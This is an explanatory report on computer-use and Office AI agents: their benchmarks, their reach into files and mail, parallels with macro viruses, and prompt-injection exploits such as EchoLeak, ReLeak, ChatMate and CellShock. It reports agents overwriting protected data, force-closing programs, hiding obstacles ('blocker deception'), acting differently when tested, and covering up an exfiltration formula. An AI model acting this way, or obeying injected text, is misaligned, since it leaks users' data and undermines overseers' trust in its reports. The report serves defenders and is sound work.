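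Google added computer use to the Gemini app for Mac on 19 November 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* that the feature launched for paying subscribers in the United States and can handle tasks with dozens of actions. Gemini works in a background window, and the user can follow it in a preview pane and give feedback partway through. GitHub's computer use feature has been in public preview on Mac and Windows since October and is aimed partly at old programs with no programming interface, command line or MCP connection.

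A company running an agent on Microsoft's cloud PCs can supervise it more closely by showing its screen as live video in the company's own software. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* explains how a person watching can take over the mouse and keyboard.

### Visible data and side effects in other programs

When an agent requests the value of cell D7 through a COM server, it receives only that value. A screenshot also shows the neighbouring columns and, if Outlook is open beside Excel, the senders and subject lines of unrelated emails. Anthropic warns that Claude can see any information visible on the screen or in the programs it is allowed to use, including other people's information, and advises users to close sensitive files first. OpenAI says that Codex can see only the programs the user has allowed. But an allowed mail program may still show far more than the task needs, and the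 model reads any text in view, including text written by outsiders.

A screenshot also leaves out hidden sheets and rows below the visible area, and a cell formatted to two decimal places displays 14.20 even if the stored price is 14.1975. An agent that copies prices from the screen could introduce small errors that add up over a large order.

The agent uses the same controls as a person, so it can work with almost any software without the developer's cooperation. The limits on add-ins don't apply to it. For example, Claude for Excel cannot run macros, but an agent that controls the mouse could click a button in the workbook that runs one.

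Restrictions on the agent's other tools may not apply to what it does on the screen either. Vaughan points out that Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach, while a click in a desktop program takes effect outside it. Anthropic and Google tell developers to run computer use in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine or container. But Anthropic states that the consumer version of Claude has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

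Codex can keep working on a locked Mac if the user has enabled this. It temporarily unlocks the computer for the task, covers every display, and locks the computer again if somebody touches the keyboard or mouse. The agent can therefore use the user's programs and logins while nobody is at the desk.

Most of these products ask for permission to use each program, but one program can open another. Suppose the manager has allowed Claude to use only Outlook, and the supplier's email contains a link. If Claude clicks it, Chrome may open the page, possibly with the manager's logins. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. Opening it sends a request for the page, along with any private data in the link's address.

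OpenAI addresses part of this problem by preventing Codex from operating terminal programs, where it could type commands that bypass its own security rules, and from approving the computer's security and privacy prompts. Outlook and Excel can also open links and start other programs, but blocking them would leave the agent unable to help with the price list.

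## What office work can agents do, and how reliably?

The best agents now complete most short office tasks on their own, but they still get parts of longer jobs wrong. Vendors' pages describe the agents' intended uses, but buyers have to rely on independent trials and benchmarks for evidence of how well they work. Independent trials are scarce, and the benchmarks often use free office software instead of Microsoft's.

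### The tasks on offer

Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365*, the product page for its Office add-ins, shows roughly what vendors offer. In Excel, Claude builds financial models from scratch, answers questions about individual cells, and updates assumptions without breaking the formulas that use them. In Word, it edits with tracked changes, replies to comment threads, and follows the company's heading styles. In PowerPoint, it builds slides in the user's template with PowerPoint's own charts. In Outlook, it picks out the emails that need attention, drafts replies, and looks for a free time across several calendars. The user must click send before any draft or invitation goes out.

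A user can also combine these tasks. Claude can open an emailed brief in Word, use Excel to build the model the brief describes, and turn the results into a presentation.

Other office work consists of copying information between programs that have no shared interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes an expense claim, for example. The agent reads the company's rules in a PDF, finds the receipts in a mailbox, and matches them to charges on a bank's website. It then takes the employee's details from an old report and enters everything in an outdated reimbursement portal. No add-in could do all this, so the agent has to work through the screen for at least some of it.

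### An accountant's trial of Claude for Excel

*Using the Claude add-in for Excel* (Stirk, 2026) describes a hands-on trial for ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. When Stirk asked for "a financial model", he usually got a simple income statement. He got a far more useful start when he asked for a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow.

Claude laid out and documented worksheets well. It wrote a clear README sheet on a workbook's structure and assumptions, and it explained the interest charge on a loan by working backwards through the formulas. It couldn't download the parliamentary constituency data Stirk wanted for one model, but it told him how to get the data and prepared the cells for him to paste it into. It also produced a useful first review of existing workbooks against ICAEW's principles for good spreadsheets.

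Claude's worst results came from circular references, which are formulas that depend on their own results. These occasionally appeared in more complex workbooks. When Stirk asked Claude to fix them, it sometimes failed, and in a few cases it also invented an explanation. He published a screenshot of one attempted fix that he was still trying to understand. Asking for built-in checks, such as a test that the balance sheet balances, improved the results, but a person still needed to review them.

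A false explanation can do more harm than an error message, because an accountant who sees an error knows to investigate but may stop looking after reading a plausible account of the formula. Stirk found that the documentation Claude wrote could also contain plausible but false statements.

He recommended treating the add-in as a "junior but enthusiastic assistant". His article describes one person's experience and gives no error rates. Anthropic has released several stronger models since the article appeared in January, so these faults are probably rarer now.

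### What an OSWorld score measures

Benchmarks provide the error rates that a trial like Stirk's can't. The best known for desktop work is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, with LibreOffice in place of Microsoft Office and Thunderbird for email. Each task has three parts, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026):

- an instruction in ordinary language, for example to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet;
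- a snapshot of a virtual machine, with the necessary files and programs already in place;
- a script that inspects the machine after the agent has finished.

According to *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the test software may save the file or reopen the program after the agent stops. It then copies the data it needs out of the virtual machine and runs the script. The script checks only the result, so the agent can reach it by any sequence of actions.

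People complete 72.4% of the tasks, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks model scores. Agents took about 16 months to reach that level. Claude scored 14.9% in 2024 and 72.5% early in 2026 (GReverse, *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%*, 2026). Between those dates, OpenAI's first computer-using agent scored 38.1% (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

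Scores have since passed the human level. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system at 90.2% as of 7 August 2026. The earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable, because OSWorld-Verified is a July 2025 rebuild of the benchmark that corrected more than 300 faults.

The rebuilt version of OSWorld still scores some runs incorrectly. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 were wrong. In eight of those, the agent had produced a valid result that the scoring script rejected. The other two involved broken tasks, such as a request for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The true scores may therefore be somewhat higher than the published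 ones. But the audit didn't examine recorded successes, so it doesn't measure how often scripts accept bad results.

### Longer jobs

The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the 108 jobs in *OSWorld 2.0* take a median of 1.6 hours. In some jobs, emails or chat messages arrive mid-task and change what the agent has to do. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Each job has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passes only some gets partial credit.

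In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the seven models in the study. It earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the jobs, at a cost of about $72 each. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. None of the models that the study compared by job length completed any of the longest jobs, which take a person more than 163 minutes.

Partial credit is useful to researchers, but an office usually needs the whole job done. An expense claim with one wrong amount, for example, is incorrect even if all the receipts are right.

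Newer models score much higher. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. These scores include partial credit, however. Opus 4.8 earned over half the credit while finishing only a fifth of the jobs, so even a model scoring 77.9% could get part of many jobs wrong. Newer models are also faster. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per job, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 40-minute estimate is well under half the median time for a person.

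Agents also have difficulty with different tasks than people do. Of the jobs that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents. One booking site had a moving pop-up that a person would close easily, but the agent's click missed because it was working from an outdated screenshot.

### Function calls and screen control on the same tasks

Tests that compare function calls with clicking on the same tasks show mixed results on which is more reliable, and much depends on the functions available.

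In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents that could use only the screen completed 70.65% of tasks, while agents limited to MCP tools completed 53.23%. Agents with both did best, at 75.12%. The tool-only agents probably did worst because they got stuck when no tool did what they needed. But the screen-only agents' success rate fell much more steeply as tasks became more complex.

*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) shows how much the quality of an agent's functions matters. It compared agents that use the screen with agents that use text commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same starting files and checks for both. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent completed 48.2%. When the researchers gave the command agent a fuller set of skills, which are packages of commands and instructions for particular programs, it completed 69.3%. The screen and command agents ran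 on different models, so the interface may not account for all of the difference between them.

Tests on Microsoft's own programs favour function calls more clearly. *PPT-Eval* (2026) tested agents on PowerPoint tasks that people complete 80% of the time. The three main commercial models it tested completed 39% to 45% when working through the screen. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 did clearly better using Anthropic's PowerPoint skill instead, even though the screen gave access to more of PowerPoint's features. All of these models are now at least a year old, so the gap between methods is more informative than the scores.

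Results in Excel follow a similar pattern. In *From Task to Tutorial* (2025), an agent that could call Excel's functions completed 39.58% of tasks, in an average of 4.57 steps. The next-best agent, built for Windows programs, completed about 31% in an average of 5.79 steps, and OpenAI's Operator averaged 8.38 steps. The other agents often selected the wrong control, a serious weakness in a program that requires precise selection and dragging. The researchers built the function-calling agent themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

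Function calls and commands also save time. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a command agent took 141 seconds on average, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they worked through the screen. The screen agents succeeded more often than the command agent, however.

The difference in success between the two interfaces may be disappearing as models improve. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) gave the same models the same operations through both interfaces, and success rates on the two stayed within four points of each other. However, these weren't office tasks, and its authors still expect the interfaces to differ in efficiency.

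For now, agents that can use both commands and the screen have an advantage. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that its own model solved 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks with both than with the screen alone. In an example from *AnyAct* (2026), an agent working in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program looked at the screen to check whether a balance sheet was already open, because no tool could provide that information. It then used function calls to add a sheet and do the calculations.

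An agent with both methods must also choose between them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that models with more successful tool use tended to complete more tasks, but that models struggled when a task required several tools together. On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the model that changed its approach most often also had the most runs that earned no credit.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

In one of those long jobs, which closely resembles the purchasing manager's, an agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook while new chat messages change the budget and the rules about vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's visible interface and kept the workbook's structure intact, but it missed one colleague's approval and so left out a purchase. That omission may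 be harder to notice than the overwritten row, because the workbook still looks tidy.

Agents can also do damage when they try to get past an obstacle. In another job, an unexpected prompt appeared in LibreOffice, and the agent repeatedly forced the program to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. On a user's own computer, the user could have lost unsaved work. Another agent, which nobody had attacked, exposed an access key when it uploaded a software project without noticing the key in one of the files.

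The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* rarely went back over their work, spending less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Dong and colleagues similarly examined 122 genuine failures and found that poor planning and failure to check results caused more of them than clicking in the wrong place, so more accurate clicking alone won't solve the problem.

A person can still correct such mistakes if the agent reports them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives mixed results on this. In simulated workplace tasks, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was already significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*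 (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

The purchasing manager could be worse off if the agent doesn't report a problem than if it visibly fails. Suppose the supplier's file is missing the page of packaging prices. The agent updates everything else, leaves last year's packaging prices in the workbook, and reports that the job is done. The manager has no reason to look for the missing page, so the finance team budgets with old figures.

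The tests may also make the models look better than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test will do better in simulated offices than in real ones.

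Even a very low error rate can be a problem when nobody checks the work. An agent that copies each price correctly 99.5% of the time will get two wrong, on average, in the supplier's list of 400. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.995 to the power of 400, or about 13%. The manager doesn't know which prices are wrong, so finding them may mean comparing all 400 with the supplier's file, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Automatic checks, such as flagging any price that has changed by more than 20%, would catch some errors but not a plausible price in the wrong row.

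How much harm a mistake does depends on whether someone can undo it. An ordinary OSWorld score doesn't reflect this, because a task counts as failed whether the agent left the file untouched or ruined it. A manager can reject a tracked change in a Word report or correct a draft email, provided someone reads it. An overwritten price in a workbook may be gone for good if there is no backup or earlier version. Once the agent has emailed a report, a finance team may copy its totals into other documents, and correcting the workbook the totals came from won't change those copies.

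## What can an agent reach, and how does the risk differ from that of macros?

The price-list job needs only three documents and one email, but an agent in the purchasing manager's Windows session can usually reach far more, because it runs with the manager's permissions (ambient authority). Office macros, small programs stored inside documents, have had similar reach since the 1990s. Microsoft spent more than two decades building defences against them, but most of those defences block code, so they don't stop ordinary text from misleading an agent.

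### What comes within reach

| | What the job needs | What else the session may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The supplier's file, the cost workbook, the new report | Every other document the manager can open, including the payroll folder |
| Network shares | The folder that holds the cost workbook | Any shared drive open to the manager's account, with colleagues' files on it |
| Mailbox | One message to the finance team | Years of correspondence, the address book, and the ability to write to anyone |
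| Saved logins | Outlook's existing login | Websites and company systems where the browser is still signed in |
| Keys and tokens | None that the agent has to read | Access keys in settings files, and tokens that other programs have stored |

The agent's tools may narrow this reach. An agent whose only tool edits workbooks can't read the browser's cookies, but one that can run arbitrary code can reach almost everything in the right-hand column.

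*TClone*, which measured this excess on OSWorld tasks, also includes a recording of a person doing the same tasks. Like the agent, the person used only a small part of what the computer offered. The number of files used was orders of magnitude below the total of more than 100,000. Two orders of magnitude would mean about a thousand files, and many of those were probably the programs' own libraries and settings. A record of what a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to what an agent needs, because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't.

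Counting files also understates how much Office data is exposed. Classic Outlook, for example, keeps its local copy of a mailbox in a single file, even if the mailbox holds ten years of email.

An agent can also inherit access from an online account. Pluto Security, a company that sells advice on using AI products safely, examined the traffic from Claude's Office add-ins after their general release in May 2026. Anthropic had instructed the model that it could not send emails or messages in Excel and PowerPoint. But the same requests gave the model access to connectors that the user had set up elsewhere in Claude, such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. When the researchers asked for a calendar invitation in PowerPoint, Claude refused, then went ahead after one follow-up question. Anthropic says the instruction was product guidance, not a security control. So a manager who connected Slack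 to Claude for another purpose may also have made it available to Claude in the cost workbook.

### Data sent to the model provider

Even when nothing goes wrong, an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers sends the provider whatever the model reads. The amount varies between products in ways users can't easily see. Pluto planted five marker values in a Word document and asked Claude for Word to multiply 47 by 23. The add-in sent Anthropic the document's entire text, including a marker in the last paragraph. It did this with every prompt and showed no preview or warning. The Excel and PowerPoint add-ins first sent only a description, such as sheet names and sizes or slide layouts, and fetched the contents when a question required them.

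If the manager asks about one column of the cost workbook, Claude may read only that column. If the manager asks it to fix one heading in a 60-page supplier contract, the whole contract goes to Anthropic, perhaps in breach of a promise to keep its terms confidential. Companies have spent years teaching staff not to paste such material into chat windows, but the add-in sends it without the manager pasting anything. Anthropic told Pluto that the add-ins were working as designed. The design is defensible because a model that has the full contract is less likely to make one clause contradict another, but users should know that the whole document is sent.

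Anthropic says it deletes the add-ins' inputs and outputs from its servers within 30 days, with some exceptions. Pluto noticed that the company's consumer privacy policy allows it to keep data for five years when individual subscribers let it train on their conversations, and that it is unclear from the two policies which period applies to the add-ins.

Pluto also warned that this traffic escapes Microsoft's audit logs because it goes directly to Anthropic. However, Anthropic lets companies send a complete record of the add-ins' activity, including prompts, responses and tool results, to their own logging systems. A company has to set this up and then protect the log as carefully as the documents, because the log contains their text.

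### Logins and stored secrets

When an agent sends the report through Outlook, it uses Outlook's existing login, and it loses that access once the manager closes the agent or signs out. A hijacked agent can do serious damage before then, but the attacker doesn't necessarily gain access they can use from another computer.

Secrets that the agent can read are more dangerous. They include a list of passwords in a text file, an access key in a program's settings, and a login code visible in an open email. Once a file tool or screenshot captures one, it becomes part of the conversation and goes to the model provider, even if the agent never uses it. A hijacked agent might also send it to an attacker. *TClone* notes that a browser or editing task rarely needs access keys or cloud credentials.

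Microsoft warns that some components Office uses store login information to save time. If one automated copy of Office serves several people, one person's request may go through with another's stored credentials. Microsoft wrote this for companies that run Office on servers, but the same risk would arise if several employees' agents shared one machine.

### Changed figures, mail rules and software

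A changed figure is the hardest kind of damage to spot in the price-list job, because the workbook is supposed to contain new prices. If the agent raises one supplier's price by 3% because of a sentence in the supplier's file, the edit looks like all the others. The agent might also change a sheet unrelated to the job, where the manager has no reason to look.

Some changes an agent makes, such as adding a mail rule or installing a program, stay in place after the agent is closed and can continue to do harm. An agent that can change Outlook's settings could create a rule that forwards invoices to an outsider or hides replies from the finance team, and Outlook would apply it to every new message. An agent that can run commands could install software, often without an administrator's password, because many Windows programs install into the user's own folders.

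Restoring the workbook from a backup therefore may not be enough. *TClone* points out that the effects of one bad action can spread across files, browser profiles, running programs and local services. The system it describes can return a whole desktop to an earlier state, but it can't recall an email or reverse an online payment.

### From Concept to ILOVEYOU

Macros let users automate commands they repeat often. According to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), the researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first real macro virus in December 1994 as a demonstration. Concept, the first to spread among the public, appeared the following summer and soon became the most widespread virus yet. It infected Word documents, which people had thought of as mere data. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that no virus had travelled in data files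 before. A Microsoft manager told the newspaper that the same thing could happen to "many, many different applications".

The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 had macros too, but viruses had never been a problem for it. Its macro language was simple and could reach files only through the program's menus, so a user would have seen any infection happen on the screen. Word's macros were far more powerful, which made them more useful and more dangerous.

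Melissa showed in March 1999 what a macro could do with a mailbox. It arrived as a Word document attached to an email. CERT (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinated responses to computer attacks, described what followed if the user opened the document with macros enabled:

1. Melissa lowered Word's macro security, so that later macros would run without a warning.
2. It sent itself through Outlook to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read.
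3. It infected Word's standard template, and with it the user's new documents.

Because the infected document was sometimes the user's own work, Melissa could also send confidential files to those 50 addresses. CERT knew of no new vulnerability that made this possible. Melissa relied on ambient authority. It used functions that Word and Outlook offered to every macro, and it ran with the permissions of whoever had opened the document.

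The Melissa virus first appeared on a Friday, and by Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations, according to *Information Security* (1999), testimony to Congress by the GAO, the US government's audit office. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. David L. Smith, who wrote the virus, later acknowledged that it had caused more than $80 million in damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

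ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000. It was an email attachment containing a script rather than a macro, but it used Outlook in the same way to send itself to everyone in the address book. It also overwrote pictures and music files and tried to install a program that stole passwords. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) reported that at least 14 variants had appeared by the first weekend. Some got past filters that companies had set up to catch the original.

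### Outlook's warnings

Microsoft (2000) responded within two weeks by announcing an update that blocked dangerous types of attachment and added the Object Model Guard, which warned users when an outside program tried to read their address book or send mail for them. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office business, called the loss of popular functions an "unprecedented step". The update came out in June with settings for administrators based partly on customer feedback, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Outlook Security Update Now Available* (2000).

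According to *Code Security Changes in Outlook 2007* (Gregg, 2006), the guard paused the call and showed a warning when an untrusted program tried to send a message. Each message needed its own approval, and the user had to wait five seconds before clicking Allow, so a program couldn't send messages in rapid succession. Reading the text of an email could also trigger a warning, because messages contain addresses. The user could allow address-book access for a limited time, but every program could then use that permission, including ones the user hadn't considered.

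The warnings annoyed people, and some developers switched to other interfaces to avoid them. Microsoft therefore turned the warnings off in Outlook 2007 on any computer with active, up-to-date antivirus software. This is still the default, according to Microsoft's *I get warnings about a program accessing email address information*.

That exception made sense when the danger was a malicious program, which antivirus software might catch. It makes much less sense for an agent, because the MCP server that operates Outlook is legitimate software. A virus scanner would normally let it run, even while the agent is following instructions from the supplier's price list. On a well-maintained office computer with default settings, the server can read the address book and send mail without a warning from Outlook.

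An administrator can restore the old behaviour by choosing the "Always warn me" setting. The five-second wait matters little for an agent that sends one report a week. However, the setting does not cover every way of sending mail. COM add-ins inside Outlook are trusted by default, and a cloud connector sends mail from Microsoft's servers without involving the desktop program. An agent that controls the mouse can click Send as the manager would, and might also click Allow unless its host application prevents it.

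### Blocking macros by origin

Office 2016 gave organisations an option to block macros in files from the internet. Martin's *Throwback Thursday* (2016) reported that macro malware was on the rise again. It was still common in early 2022, when the security company Expel traced 82% of pre-ransomware incidents to either macro-enabled Word documents or zipped script files, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

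Microsoft made blocking the default that year, 27 years after Concept. The control depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from untrusted places, such as browser downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office blocks macros in a marked file unless it finds a reason to trust the file, such as a trusted folder, a recognised publisher's signature, a company policy or the user's earlier approval. When it blocks them, it shows a banner with no button to enable them. Users can still remove the mark in the file's properties.

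Some files from other people don't have the mark. It is missing from files that OneDrive synchronises to the computer and from files opened from a SharePoint site with "Open in Desktop App". The new default doesn't apply to Office on a Mac or in a browser.

Despite these gaps, the method has a great advantage over virus scanning because it doesn't depend on identifying malicious macros. Office blocks all macros unless there is a reason to trust the file, and most people can read an invoice or a price list without them.

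### Office with nobody watching

Microsoft advises against unattended automation mostly because of reliability, but also because of hostile files. Office doesn't protect an automated system from running macros unintentionally, and if the system runs under an administrator's account, the macros may have full privileges. Microsoft therefore tells developers not to open files uploaded by anonymous visitors.

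Companies wanted unattended automation despite advice against it, and Microsoft now sells a licence for it. Microsoft's *Considerations for unattended automation of Office* still advises against it.

An agent that works in the manager's signed-in session avoids many of the technical problems. But if the manager leaves it to process suppliers' attachments overnight, it opens outsiders' files unattended and with a trusted person's permissions, which is much of what Microsoft warned about. Running the agent under a separate account with few permissions would reduce the danger.

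### Hostile text instead of hostile code

The security company PromptArmor has hijacked spreadsheet assistants in its own tests. Its guide, *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, argues that macro-era controls don't apply to these attacks because "the dangerous content is just text". This is true of macro blocking, since a price list with a misleading sentence in one cell contains no macro for Office to block. Blocking text as well wouldn't work, because an agent has to read the text to use the price list, whereas a person can use it with macros turned off.

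Attackers also need less help from the victim. The Melissa macro virus did no harm until someone opened the attachment and permitted macros (CERT, 1999), whereas an agent told to sort the inbox opens messages by itself. The agent can also search for what it needs, so an attacker doesn't have to know where the payroll file is or what the sheets are called, as a macro writer might.

PromptArmor adds that the potential damage is wider than with macros, since anyone who can edit a cell can plant hostile text at any time. This is true of who can attack and when, but less convincing about what an attack can reach, because Melissa and ILOVEYOU already had the victim's full permissions. Macros were also more dependable for the attacker, because a macro does the same thing every time it runs, while a model may ignore the hostile text.

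Some of the other controls can still apply to agents. The Mark of the Web still records that the supplier's file came from outside, so a host application could check for it and withhold the email tool while the agent works on a marked file. At present, the user has to make much of this judgement. Anthropic's *Claude in Excel* advises using only trusted spreadsheets, which is of little help to a purchasing manager who handles vendor files all day.

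The mark also applies to the file rather than its text. When the manager copies the supplier's table into the cost workbook, the copy includes the hostile sentence but not the mark, so a control based on origin would treat the sentence as the manager's own.

Protected View, the read-only mode in which Office opens files from the internet, helps a little by keeping the supplier's file from changing and limiting what its active content can do. But an agent can still read the text in a screenshot, and a file library bypasses Protected View because it opens the file without Office. Protected View also doesn't cover the cost workbook, where the agent would do the damage.

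Limits on sending are more reliable because they can work even after the text has misled the agent. Outlook's "Always warn me" setting is one example. Excel can also warn before a workbook connects to the internet, but PromptArmor found at least five situations in which no warning appears. Two of these are when the user created the workbook on the same computer and when the user has marked the file as trusted. The manager's own cost workbook could easily meet both conditions.

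Macro blocking is still worth keeping on, since suppliers' files can contain macros as well as misleading text. But it doesn't cover code that the agent writes itself, which has no mark because it didn't arrive in a file from the internet. PromptArmor notes that assistants can generate scripts in Excel that run with the user's identity. An agent with broad access to the computer might also remove the mark from a file, as the manager can, or loosen Office's security settings, as Melissa did.

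## How can a document or email take over the agent?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, a stranger puts instructions in a document or email, and the agent that reads it follows them using its user's access. Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on Claude for Excel, and on a spreadsheet assistant from Ramp, a financial software company. Some attacks sent private data to an outsider. Another changed the figures in a report and copied the attacker's instructions into the new file.

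### Why a model obeys text in a file

The model receives the purchasing manager's request and the supplier's price list as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably take account of where each part came from. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* calls this the "original sin" of prompt injection. Training the model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work, because office documents are full of instructions that the user wants followed. Suppose the price list has a note that the new prices apply from 1 January and that buyers should add 4% for deliveries to islands. An agent that ignored the note would get the cost workbook wrong. If another sentence is an instruction to send last year's costs to an outside address, the agent has to reject it, even though it is in the same file and similarly worded. The model has to judge each time whether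 following an instruction would serve the manager's purpose.

People are fairly good at recognizing requests that don't fit the situation. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* attributes this to several layers of context, including a group's norms and an institution's procedures. Fast-food workers, for example, know roughly what to expect in the job and have someone to ask when a request is strange. A purchasing clerk would likewise find it odd to see a request for the payroll file in a price list. An agent gets most of its information about the company, the supplier and the job from its input text, some of which an attacker may have written.

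Office work also brings in outside text all day. Anyone can email the manager, suppliers send attachments, and staff download market data or copy tables from websites. Colleagues build files from this material, so even a document from the finance team can contain hostile text. The user doesn't always choose what the agent reads. An assistant that searches a mailbox for relevant messages may retrieve one the user has never opened.

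### Emails that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office products, answers questions using the emails, chats and files that the user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot use this access against the user, and told Microsoft. They named the attack EchoLeak and published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

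EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, so the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything in it. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions and put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, sending the information to the attacker's server. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker didn't need a login because Copilot had already searched with the employee's permissions.

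Microsoft already had a classifier, an automatic check meant to catch hostile instructions before they reached the model, and filters that restricted the links and images in Copilot's answers. The email got past the classifier easily, and the filters had gaps. Aim's researchers could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee would have had no reason to suspect it.

Aim proposed calling the flaw an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company had made the model use information from inside it. Willison thought the term unnecessary, since he had already seen this kind of theft in about a dozen products.

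The same researchers did it again in 2026. They now work for Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025, and on 3 December 2026 they disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) presents in *ReLeak* as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an unread email, but the data left by different routes, as Faisal (2026) describes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*:

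- through images in Copilot's answers;
- through Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot created, when Microsoft's own systems later processed them;
- through program code that Copilot ran in a sandbox.

The sandbox was supposed to have no outside connection. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) warns developers that even a documented block on outgoing traffic may not hold.

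Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September, four to seven weeks after Cato's report. It fixed the flaw involving generated files on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November, each more than 11 weeks after Cato reported it. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

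According to Faisal, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from saying so, but the evidence supports its conclusion. Almost two years after Aim's first report, Copilot was still following instructions in a stranger's email, and Microsoft's injection defences had stopped none of the three attacks. Copilot had since gained new abilities, such as creating files, and each one added a way for data to leak.

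In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the attacker has to decide what to steal before sending the email. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Rubrik, describes an August 2026 demonstration that removed that limit. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, the document opened a live channel into the conversation, through which an attacker could send prompts, read Copilot's replies and choose the next question. An attacker who knew nothing about the company could therefore start by asking what data was there. In the demonstration, the attacker read the victim's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time.

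### Spreadsheet assistants that leaked financial data

Users may bring hostile text into a spreadsheet themselves. In *CellShock*, PromptArmor describes a November 2025 test of Claude for Excel on a workbook that contained a confidential financial model. The testers copied in a table of industry growth statistics from an outside source, with hostile instructions in it, and asked Claude to compare the company with the industry and visualise the result. Claude summarised the confidential figures and inserted a formula that sent them to a server the testers controlled. The server's log contained revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins.

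Claude had asked for permission, but its request described the change only as adding a visualisation and didn't show the formula. Excel then sent the data out from the user's own computer. It showed no warning because the tester had created the workbook there.

In some runs, Claude also removed the evidence. It checked the new cell before the image had finished loading, mistook the blank space for an error, and replaced it with an ordinary chart. By then, the data had already been sent out.

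PromptArmor recorded the attack on 18 November, during a private beta. By the time it retested the public version on 24 November, Anthropic had responded by adding a warning about content that can contact outside servers and making Claude Opus 4.5 the default model. PromptArmor found the new model much more resistant, though not immune. The warning didn't always appear, and the same attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select. The public version also let users upload files and images to the chat, which could carry hostile text too. Anthropic later added a red warning that displays the full formula. Both models are now about a year old, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on the current Claude.

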